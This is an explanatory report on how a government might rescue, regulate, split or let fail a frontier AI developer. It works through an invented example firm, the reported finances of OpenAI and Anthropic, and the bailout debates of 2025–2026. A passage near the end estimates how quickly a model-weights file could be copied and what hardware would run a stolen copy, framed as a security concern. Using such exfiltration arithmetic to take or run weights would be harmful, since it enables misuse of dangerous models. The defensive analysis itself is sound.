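# Government options for rescuing or splitting a frontier AI developer

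## What a rescue or a break-up would involve

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A government may one day have to decide what to do with such a company if it runs out of money, or if its models become too dangerous or too important to leave under its owners' control. The government could lend to the company, buy some or all of it, give it orders, divide it, arrange its sale, or leave it to an insolvency court. Governments have intervened in these ways in carmakers, engine makers and nuclear firms. A frontier developer is unusual because its most valuable asset is a file that anyone with access can copy, and the computers needed to run it mostly belong to other companies.

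The problem is most serious for developers with no parent company to cover their losses, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which can cover DeepMind's losses with income from its other businesses.

### What the company does

A developer needs compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, to train and run its models. Training creates or improves a model by using huge amounts of text and other data to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The company stores the weights as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model with suitable software and chips. Running the model for users is called inference. Customers pay for it by subscription or by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes.

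Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, provides the best public evidence so far of these costs. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, $2.4 billion of that spending went on serving paying customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

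The later arithmetic uses an invented company, the "example firm". It earns $30 billion a year and spends $54 billion: $24 billion on compute for training, $18 billion on compute for inference, and $12 billion on staff and everything else. It has $6 billion in cash and owes $20 billion to secured lenders. Its flagship model is a 2-terabyte file, small enough to fit on one portable drive. The example firm is much weaker financially than Anthropic was in 2026, when Anthropic spent a far smaller share of its revenue on inference.

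A developer also has safety functions, meaning the people and systems that guard the weights, test models, watch for misuse and respond to incidents. They matter because, as Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in that view. Even so, a rescue that kept the product online but lost the safety functions could leave the public worse off than a shutdown would.

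### Why the safety functions are hard to lift out

A government could not easily take over a frontier AI developer's safety functions and leave the rest to the market, because those functions are closely connected to the business in several ways.

A break-up that put safety work in a separate body would have to divide the staff. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and on the model's alignment with human values. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and serve its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This is the company's own account, and it shows that the skills overlap.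 A separate safety body might still be able to hire its own engineers, but it would lose the ability to borrow a hundred of them quickly.

Safety testing and commercial work also share computers. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the company does not disclose how it divides the total. Testing a model for dangerous abilities uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or train a successor. Some physical separation is possible, since Mathur also reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. But those clusters train and run the models, so they serve the business as well as its security.

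Monitoring for misuse depends on access to the systems that serve customers. Automated filters check requests and answers, and account records let staff link suspicious requests to one another. If a break-up separated the safety organisation from the customer business, the safety organisation would lose access to the traffic it monitors, and the buyer of the customer business would be running a service without misuse monitoring.

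Nobody buys incident response from a developer as a product, so the developer pays for it with revenue from customers, topped up by money from investors and lenders. Safety work can also hold that revenue back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that followed from later launches. In the example firm, the safety budget is an unspecified part of the $12 billion for staff and other costs, plus an unspecified share of the compute. If the safety work became an independent company, it would have expenses from the first day and no income unless a government, an industry levy or a contract with the remaining business paid for it.

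### Short of cash, or worth less than it owes

A firm is illiquid when it cannot pay the bills that fall due this month. It is insolvent when it owes more than it is worth. (Many legal systems treat either condition as a ground for insolvency proceedings, but the economic difference decides whether a loan can help.)

The example firm spends $24 billion a year more than it earns, or $2 billion a month. Its $6 billion in cash lasts three months, and in the fourth it is illiquid. It is also insolvent if its weights, staff, contracts and customers would bring in less than the $20 billion it owes. If a buyer would pay $45 billion, the firm can cover its debt, and a loan could keep it running until a sale or a new round of investment. If the best offer is $15 billion, another loan only adds to debts that the firm already cannot repay.

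The firm's revenue exactly covers inference, staff and other costs, so the whole shortfall is training. Stopping training may not close the gap, because customers may move to rivals with newer models and the firm may have to pay for the computers whether it uses them or not. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of it payable regardless of use, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, against revenue running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. That comparison sets future costs against past sales, and Anthropic's sales have been growing very fast, but it shows how a developer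 with healthy margins could run short of cash if demand merely stopped growing.

Commitments of this kind also make it harder to tell whether a firm is illiquid or insolvent. They aren't debts while the contracts run normally, but if the firm breaks the contracts, the suppliers can claim damages, less whatever they recover by renting the machines to someone else. Suppose those claims came to $50 billion for the example firm, which would sell for $45 billion. Its debts would rise from $20 billion to $70 billion, and it would go from comfortably solvent to insolvent. The size of the commitments can also be uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives two estimates for Anthropic, $518 billion and $807 billion, which count different things, and the public filing leaves the company's own total blank.

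A large reported loss settles neither question. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, and Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* described the company as "bleeding money". But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains that $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. The company had become more valuable, which made the notes worth more to their holders, and accounting rules count that as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as showing $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, which would mean Anthropic was far from illiquid.

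Lenders have to judge from outside whether a developer is solvent, and they may get it wrong or decline to judge. Common Dreams summarises a report on circular deals by two advocacy groups, the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. In these deals, one company funds another's AI project, and the recipient spends the money on the funder's products. This makes it hard to tell how much of the industry's revenue is genuine. A solvent developer could therefore fail to find a lender because it cannot prove it is solvent.

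### The order of payment

When a firm fails, insolvency law sets the order in which people are paid. Secured lenders come first, up to the value of the assets they hold as security. The costs of the procedure and, in many countries, some wages and taxes also get priority. Ordinary creditors, such as suppliers, landlords, unsecured lenders and customers who paid in advance, share what remains in proportion to their claims. Shareholders receive something only if every creditor is paid in full, which is rare.

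Suppose the example firm's assets bring in $45 billion after costs, its secured lenders have a claim on all of them, and it owes other creditors the $50 billion from abandoned computer contracts. The secured lenders recover their $20 billion in full. The other creditors divide the remaining $25 billion, or 50 cents for each dollar of their claims, and the shareholders get nothing. If the assets brought in only $15 billion, the secured lenders would take everything and still lose $5 billion.

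In this industry, one company may hold several claims on a failed developer that rank differently for repayment. Hindustan Times notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If Anthropic failed, each could lose money as a shareholder, claim payment as a supplier and bid for the assets as a rival. A government negotiating with the creditors would have to know which of these interests mattered most to each company.

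A government that puts money into a developer also has a claim on its assets if the developer fails. The government is among the first to be paid if it lent against security, but if it bought shares it is paid last, after the suppliers and lenders its money helped to pay.

This ranking does not protect the public's interest in keeping the weights away from people who would misuse them, or in keeping a hospital's AI service running. An ordinary liquidator has to raise money for creditors, and so would treat the weights as an asset to sell. Some countries have a procedure called special administration for businesses such as energy suppliers, which puts maintaining an essential service ahead of paying creditors.

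### The options

Ownership, control and cost can fall to different people, so the table separates them. For example, under the terms in Anthropic's filing, a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board, and the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither holding carries any right to profits. A government could therefore buy every share that carries a right to profits and still not control the company.

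| Option | Who owns the firm | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Let it fail** under ordinary insolvency law | Shareholders at first; creditors or buyers afterwards | Managers or an insolvency official, under a court | Shareholders, then creditors; customers bear the disruption |
| **Guarantee or lend** | Existing shareholders | Existing managers, within the terms of the loan | The firm, through interest and fees; taxpayers if it defaults |
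| **Buy shares** | Existing shareholders and the state | The board; the state only as far as its shares carry votes | Taxpayers at the start; existing shareholders, whose portion shrinks |
| **Take a veto**, for example through a "golden share" | Existing shareholders | The board, except on named decisions that the state can block | Shareholders, if the veto lowers the firm's value; little public money |
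| **Direct the firm** by legal order | Existing shareholders | The state on matters within the order; the board on the rest | The firm, unless the law provides compensation |
| **Own it** (nationalisation) | The state, wholly or through a controlling share | Ministers, or a board they appoint | Taxpayers, for the purchase and for later losses |
| **Split it** | The owners of two or more successor firms | A court, regulator or government draws the line; each successor's board then runs its part | Shareholders and creditors; taxpayers if one part cannot support itself |
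| **Sell it**, whole or in parts | The buyer | The seller or a court picks the buyer, and the state may set conditions | The buyer; taxpayers if the state adds money to close the deal |

The options are listed roughly from least to most intrusive. Selling comes last because owners who are forced to sell lose their ownership altogether, though a sale they want may need only regulatory approval.

The options in the table also address different problems. A loan relieves a cash shortage but does nothing about a dangerous model unless the loan comes with conditions. A veto or a legal order can restrain a dangerous firm even if it has plenty of money, but provides no funding to a firm that can't pay its bills. Governments can therefore combine these options. A state might lend for three months in return for a veto over any transfer of the weights, and use the time to find a buyer. It might also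 nationalise a firm to split it, and later sell the parts.

Some help fits none of the table's rows. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. A government could partly rescue a struggling developer by excusing it from a legal duty, without making any payment that voters would notice.

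Some advocates support letting a developer fail. The report that Common Dreams describes proposes orderly liquidation for failed AI firms, with federal aid going to workers and households instead. On 20 November 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to reject any public rescue in advance, continuing a dispute that flared up in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" and then backed away from the idea.

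As of November 2026, no frontier developer is known to have gone through a full version of any outcome in the table, including failure. There are only partial precedents, and most have been discussed rather than carried out. The US government bought about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion under a 2025 agreement that gave it no board seat. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the president told *TIME* "I might" when asked about similar stakes in the two developers. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, had already reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5% public stake in each leading AI company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that India might take a small share of Sarvam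 AI, a domestic developer, in return for public support.

Pentagon officials have also reportedly discussed using a legal power, the Defense Production Act, to pressure the board of the chip maker Nvidia. The act lets the president require companies to put government orders first. This account is second-hand, from a *Washington Post* report that Horowitz cites in an opinion column, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, and it concerns a supplier rather than an AI developer.

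A government's minority stake in a chip maker reveals little about how to run a frontier AI developer and nothing about how to split one. Evidence on the more intrusive options has to come from other industries, where the main assets were factories and reactors that nobody could copy.

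## Deciding whether to step in

Before choosing among these options, a government has to decide whether to act at all. Five questions, taken in order, can guide it:

1. Is the trouble about money, safety or both?
2. Could rivals replace the service?
3. Would losses spread to lenders, cloud firms and pension savers?
4. Would failure expose dangerous models?
5. Would helping people directly cost less than saving the firm?

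The government looks first at what caused the trouble, because the cause rules out some remedies. If rivals could serve the developer's customers and only investors would lose money, the public has little reason to save the business, although someone would still have to guard the models. The government compares costs last, because the comparison matters only once it has found something worth protecting.

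### The dispute of November 2025

The public argument about rescuing AI developers began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. A backstop is a promise to cover lenders' losses if the borrower can't pay, so lenders charge less interest. In *OpenAI probably can’t make ends meet. That’s where you come in*, Marcus, a critic of the industry, quotes Friar as calling AI "almost a national strategic asset". He compares OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of obligations with its revenue of $13 billion, a figure Altman had disputed as too low.

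Friar soon withdrew the remark. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, also ruled out a rescue. He said the US had at least five major frontier developers: "If one fails, others will take its place" (Albergotti, *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, 2025).

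Less than three weeks later, according to the Open Markets Institute, Sacks posted that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The two statements are consistent only if developers fail one at a time.

OpenAI had also asked the government to reduce the risk of chip manufacturing and extend a manufacturing tax credit to the AI supply chain, according to Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. Leicht thinks critics were wrong to treat these proposals as requests for a bailout. Such support would help a whole industry to build, whereas a guarantee for OpenAI's data centres would move one company's risk to taxpayers.

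### What the developers' finances show

OpenAI was still spending far more than it earned in late 2026, while Anthropic was close to breaking even. The companies' financial figures vary widely in reliability.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites press reports of an investor presentation that put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a *Financial Times* figure of $13.5 billion for the quarterly loss. The two figures probably define the loss differently. OpenAI reported an adjusted operating margin of -109%, and 109% of $10 billion is $10.9 billion, so the lower figure appears to be an adjusted one that excludes some costs. Companies often exclude the cost of shares they give to staff.

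Anthropic's results show how much such adjustments can matter. In the same quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. Its adjusted margin was 15%, which would mean a profit of about $2.5 billion, according to a Russian-language article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Anthropic's lead in revenue is therefore smaller than it looks.

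Run rates are weaker evidence because they scale revenue from a short recent period up to a year, and a company can pick an unusually good month. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Investors had heard a figure of $70 billion in September, but it included partners' gross revenue.

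Forecasts are weaker still. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites unnamed people who expect OpenAI to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If sales fall short of that, the company will have to cut spending or find more cash than it has forecast. Its compute commitments are even harder to determine. The *Journal* puts them at about $750 billion to the end of the decade, roughly half the total Marcus gave a year earlier, but the two figures may not count the same contracts.

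Valuations reflect what investors will pay for a small part of a company, and they can change faster than a government can act. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. If spending is $45 billion a year, $11 billion lasts about three months. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. Anthropic's shares fell more than 20% within about a day of listing in November, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*.

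### Money, safety or both

The example firm starts with three months of cash at its current loss of $2 billion a month. Suppose customers cut their spending by 20% and costs stay the same because the firm has already rented its computers. Annual revenue falls to $24 billion, the loss rises to $2.5 billion a month, and the cash lasts 2.4 months.

The firm could lose revenue on that scale without a general collapse in demand. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the example firm relied on five customers to the same degree, a four-fifths cut in their spending would reduce its revenue by 20%.

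| Example firm (invented) | Revenue a year | Costs a year | Loss a month | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | $30bn | $54bn | $2.0bn | 3 months |
| Revenue falls 20% | $24bn | $54bn | $2.5bn | 2.4 months |
| Revenue falls 20%, training compute halved | $24bn | $42bn | $1.5bn | 4 months |
| Revenue falls 20%, training stopped | $24bn | $30bn | $0.5bn | 12 months |

The last two rows assume that the firm can get out of its training contracts without paying anything immediately. To do that, it would probably need a bankruptcy court or suppliers willing to wait a long time for payment.

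A safety measure can strain the same budget. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay in training a powerful model because of security concerns. Anthropic could afford the delay of at least six weeks that it announced in November, but the example firm might not survive one. Another six weeks of losses would use up about $2.8 billion, nearly half its cash, before the new model brought in any money.

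A developer's sales can depend heavily on its latest model. OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September, according to the *Journal*'s sources. Then GPT-6.2 got a cool reception, and neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as managers had planned. A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons risks a similar stall in sales.

A shortage of cash can also weaken safety. Managers who have three months of money left and expect the next model to win back customers have a strong reason to cut testing short. They would also look for savings, and safety work brings in no revenue of its own. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) expects the big technology companies to respond to a crash by firing workers and pausing spending on "cost centers", including research. Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets Institute's report against bailouts and once practised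 employment law, recalls that companies merging with a rival tended first to cut support staff who earned no revenue, such as the engineers who find bugs. Neither author is writing about safety teams, but those teams would be in a similar position.

If a firm is short of money and also plans a launch that worries the government, unconditional funding could pay for that launch, while an order to delay it without funding could bankrupt the firm.

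### Could rivals replace the service?

Sacks's claim is plausible when one developer fails because of its own mistakes, since customers can switch quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after the launch of GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s, as Freedom Bunker relays from the *Journal*. But OpenRouter's customers probably find switching easier than a bank or hospital that has built one company's model into its own software, so such rapid shifts may not be typical.

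Rivals could also take over the failed firm's resources. Albergotti argues that a technology company is mostly a group of talented people whom failure "usefully scatters" to other employers. Leicht adds that data centres and chips would have other uses, whereas a government would have to spend heavily to convert a failed carmaker's plants. The loss of one developer therefore looks temporary, provided its rivals have the money to hire the staff and rent the machines.

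That condition would fail if a shock hit every developer at once. Suppose five developers had the example firm's finances and a price war cut each one's revenue by 20%. Each would have 2.4 months of cash, and none could afford to take on another's computers. The survivors would be developers with rich parent companies, such as Google DeepMind. Sacks would still be right that somebody could provide the service, but only one or two of the five competitors he was counting on might remain.

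Such a shock could also start with a developer's failure. Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could survive the failure of OpenAI, because it would break up a network of deals and damage confidence in AI generally. The market fall of 20 November 2026 gives his view some support. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 20% that day, and Nvidia's fell by more than 12% after Reuters reported that the financial regulator was examining its accounts. Investors seem to treat these companies as one bet, although a fall in share prices alone does not stop a developer from paying its bills.

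Even if customers could manage without the firm, the state might want to keep it for strategic reasons. The US rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 with $250 million in loan guarantees because it did not want to lose its largest defence contractor. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Albergotti, says that an AI backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" if winning a race with China is a matter of survival. AI infrastructure also takes a long time to build and has uncertain returns, which can deter private investors from worthwhile projects.

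Scherer rejects the comparison with Lockheed. He argues that the money in the AI boom goes to chatbots and similar systems, which make too many errors for life-or-death decisions, and that the state could fund useful military work through its own research agencies. Part of his evidence comes from Pentagon exercises in 2023 and 2024, which used models that developers have since replaced several times. He also reports that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude to rank targets in the Iran war. He means this as a warning about reliability, but it also suggests that the military would have had to find a replacement if Anthropic had closed.

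The timing of a rescue weakens the strategic argument for it. Leicht points out that a government would be calling AI indispensable just after customers had spent less on it than expected. And a country can need AI without needing a particular company. When the Penn Central railroad asked for help in 1970, Congress refused and the company went bankrupt. Congress then passed laws to salvage the useful parts, and publicly funded Amtrak followed in 1971.

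### Would the losses spread?

A developer's failure could hurt pension savers. If the developer stopped paying for computers, a cloud firm that had borrowed to buy them might be unable to repay its lenders. Many of those lenders are private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and get much of their money from pension schemes and life insurers. The funds would write down their loans, savers would lose money, and other businesses would find it harder to borrow.

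In the earlier example, the computer suppliers claimed $50 billion from the failed firm and recovered half, so they would have lost $25 billion in the first step alone. Whether the losses spread further would depend on how much the suppliers had borrowed. Horowitz cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 circular deals since 2023, in which about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt were behind $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. He also notes that CoreWeave, a cloud firm specialising in AI, has about $50 billion of debt. In November 2026, insuring $10 million of that debt against default cost about $1.3 million a year, which suggests investors thought default quite likely.

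The investor Steve Eisman, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, said on a podcast that an OpenAI bankruptcy would immediately put the US economy into recession, according to Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*. He was not predicting such a bankruptcy, and his claim is a judgement rather than an estimate from a model.

Two of the main opponents of bailouts disagree about the risk of contagion. Scherer thinks it is much smaller than with banks, because technology companies don't hold the money that households need to pay their bills. A court can freeze a developer's assets for months without stopping anyone's wages, so ordinary bankruptcy can handle the failure. Ramzanali is more worried, and describes a milder outcome like the end of the dot-com boom, when Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs, and a worse one like 2008, when nearly nine million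 Americans lost theirs. He expects trouble to spread through private credit and the shares that chipmakers, cloud firms and developers hold in one another.

Evidence conflicts on how much the economy depends on AI. Ramzanali reports that AI-related investment accounted for more than 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, while Scherer cites later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to growth over the year. Imports may explain part of the difference, since a company that buys foreign chips raises investment without raising domestic output.

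Both authors still conclude that the government should not save the developer. Scherer compares contagion to a row of dominoes and argues that the government can stop the falling ones from hitting others instead of holding them all up. For financial firms, he favours faster bankruptcy, in which ownership passes immediately from shareholders to creditors. This is sound in principle, but he admits that current law is too weak for it. In a crisis, a government would have to use its existing powers, and it might find it easier to make a quick loan to one developer than to create a new system for failing funds.

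Jobs are a weaker argument for stepping in. General Motors employed 242,000 people in 2008. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees when Scherer wrote in 2026, and he gives a figure of 2,200 for CoreWeave.

### Would failure expose dangerous models?

If the example firm went bankrupt, its flagship model would be easier to steal than a carmaker's factories, because it fits on a portable drive and the people guarding it may be looking for other jobs. A model that could help someone attack computer networks would be dangerous whether or not it ever made money. It would be at least as dangerous in a thief's hands as in the developer's, and probably more so without the developer's safeguards.

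Albergotti recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, almost every employee threatened to move to Microsoft. He uses the episode to show that talent survives a company's collapse. It also shows a security risk, because a developer could within days lose most of the people who know how to protect its systems.

The main arguments against bailouts hardly address this problem. Ramzanali mentions national-security incidents as a separate kind of crisis and discusses only the effects of over-investment. Scherer asks whether generative AI is useful enough to the armed forces to deserve a rescue, not who would guard the weights.

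The government could keep the models safe without saving the company. The example firm spends $1 billion a month on staff and other expenses besides computers. The guards, engineers and testers who protect the weights would cost a fraction of that, while covering the whole firm's shortfall would cost $2 billion a month. If officials were unsure how dangerous the models were, paying for a few months of protection would be the cautious choice, because a leak could not be reversed and they could stop paying at any time.

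### Would helping people directly cost less?

Compensating the example firm's suppliers for their entire $25 billion loss would take a one-time government payment only slightly larger than one year of the firm's losses, and nobody proposes compensation that generous. Helping employees would cost even less. Paying each of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees $100,000 would cost $400 million, about three days of the company's projected cash burn for 2026.

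Scherer would direct help to retirees, utility customers and insurance policyholders. Utilities have borrowed heavily to build power supplies for data centres, and their ordinary customers could end up paying for them. Ramzanali proposes making unemployment insurance more generous, creating a public jobs programme and turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud.

Saving the firm could still be cheaper if the shortage were brief. Suppose a buyer would pay $45 billion for the example firm but needed three months to complete the purchase, and a $6 billion loan would cover the shortfall. If the loan ranked just behind the $20 billion of secured debt, the government would be fully repaid as long as the sale raised at least $26 billion. The rescue might then cost the public nothing, while a sudden collapse would leave thousands of people needing help.

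The decision to step in would depend largely on whether the developer's assets are worth what it claims. Firms seeking a rescue usually say they are sound businesses that are short of cash, and Scherer advises governments to value them by what their assets would sell for today. He notes that the Federal Reserve took more than a decade to sell the assets it accepted when it rescued Bear Stearns in 2008, and earned about 1% a year, less than inflation. Waiting to sell AI chips would be riskier, because they last less than ten years and lose value whenever a better chip appears.

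He also argues that a sound firm does not need a bailout, since US law already offers Chapter 11, a procedure that protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises. This could work for the example firm, which would break even without its $24 billion of training contracts if its customers stayed. But a company in Chapter 11 still needs cash for its daily bills, and in a panic private lenders may refuse to provide it. When General Motors and Chrysler went through the procedure in 2009, the government lent them the money.

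Scherer anticipates other arguments a developer might make for a rescue. It might call the rescue an investment, but private investors have already put enormous sums into AI, so their refusal to provide more would be a warning. It might blame regulators, local opposition to data centres, Chinese competition or customers who failed to use AI properly. He thinks the industry could have foreseen all of these problems and caused several of them. A recession that began elsewhere would be a better excuse. The airlines had a very good excuse after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress gave them a $15 billion package, but Delta, Northwest, United and US Airways all filed for bankruptcy within four years.

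### Moral hazard

The prospect of a rescue also creates moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. If a developer expects a rescue, it can commit to more computers than it can afford, keeping the profits if demand grows and leaving the losses to taxpayers if it doesn't. Its lenders also have less reason to check whether it can repay them.

The example firm could benefit even if the rescue never came. If lenders became confident that the government would step in, and charged two percentage points less interest on the firm's $20 billion of debt, it would save $400 million a year. Taxpayers would then bear the risk of funding a rescue, though nobody had voted for them to take it on.

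Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wants a bailout. He thinks it gains more from seeming too important to fail, which reassures investors and the foreign governments that sign deals with it, and makes politicians afraid to withdraw support. The company builds this impression through its links to the stock market, through deals that give other powerful organisations a stake in its survival, and by becoming almost synonymous with AI. Some of this is ordinary business, so a government can't easily tell whether a company has grown important or has made itself hard to abandon.

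He also thinks the strategy may fail. Governments usually rescue companies that employ many voters or serve a clear strategic purpose, and AI companies are unpopular. Opposition to a bailout comes from both sides of American politics. Horowitz, a conservative, accuses Republicans of drifting back towards "too big to fail". Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a resolution that progressive House Democrats drafted in October 2026. The resolution would have Congress refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to firms brought down by an AI crash, and instead help the people harmed.

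The mention of regulatory support would also cover covert bailouts. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bill the Senate approved in November 2026 would be one, because it would make data centres easier to build. They also point to a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. It is debatable whether these measures amount to a bailout, since easier construction rules would help healthy companies as well as failing ones. A limit on liability creates moral hazard more directly, because a developer that doesn't pay for the damage its models cause has less reason to prevent it.

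Governments find it hard to keep promises never to rescue anyone. US officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, partly because the public had objected to earlier rescues, and almost immediately had to save the insurer AIG. In March 2023, regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday. By Sunday evening, under pressure from the bank's wealthy clients, they had guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. An AI developer with two months of cash left would give officials more time, but only if they learned of the shortage when its managers did.

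## Taking stock of weights, computers, staff and contracts

Once a government has decided to act, it has to find out what assets the developer has. At a carmaker, officials could check the machines in the plants against a list and review the suppliers' invoices. A frontier AI developer's main assets are its weights, computers, staff and contracts, and the developer may not fully control any of them.

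The law firm Baker Donelson, in its briefing *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, treats working out what the company owns as the first difficulty in an AI company's bankruptcy. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues recommend that technical specialists work alongside the lawyers. They cite Builder.ai, which went bankrupt in 2025 amid allegations that its programmers did by hand what it sold as AI. Both works mostly concern companies that build on somebody else's model. Chafetz and colleagues deliberately exclude companies that develop and run their own, so there is little legal guidance on the case that matters most here.

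### Files that anyone can copy

Officials would first need a list of every model, including unreleased ones and the intermediate versions that engineers save during training. For each model, they would need to know where the copies are, who can open them and who holds the encryption keys. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though this is likely to become rarer.

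The example firm's flagship model is a 2-terabyte file, or 16,000 gigabits, since a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes and a byte is eight bits. A line carrying 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, transfers the file in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. An engineer can first shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, which reduces the transfer time to under seven minutes but loses some of the model's quality.

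Two servers with eight top-end AI chips each would give a thief enough memory to run a stolen model of this size for a few users. Serving millions of customers takes far more machines, so a shortage of computers would stop a thief from competing with the developer but not from using the model to plan a cyberattack.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so officials cannot detect a copy by looking for something missing. Inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can find missing fuel by weighing what is there and comparing the result with the records. Officials can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that shows whether two files are identical, but only for files they have already found. Logs of past transfers also help, unless somebody made a copy before the logging began or could edit the logs. Inspectors cannot confirm a manager's sworn statement that every copy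 has been deleted.

The state can buy the company that owns the weights, or use compulsory powers to obtain a copy. Either way, its legal rights are weaker than they would be over a factory. According to Baker Donelson, companies usually protect weights as trade secrets, if they protect them at all, and a court will ask whether the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company in financial trouble may have cut its security budget and find this hard to show. Police can recover a machine stolen from a state-owned factory, but once somebody publishes a state-owned model, the trade secret is lost and the state has little legal means of stopping others from using the file.

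### What the security standards require

The usual vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker than the last. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups or disloyal employees, and level 5 a state that has made the developer a top-priority target. In a summary of the same title, Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights.

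The most detailed later work is a draft standard for level 5, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They have in mind an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but the draft is voluntary and its requirements go well beyond normal commercial practice:

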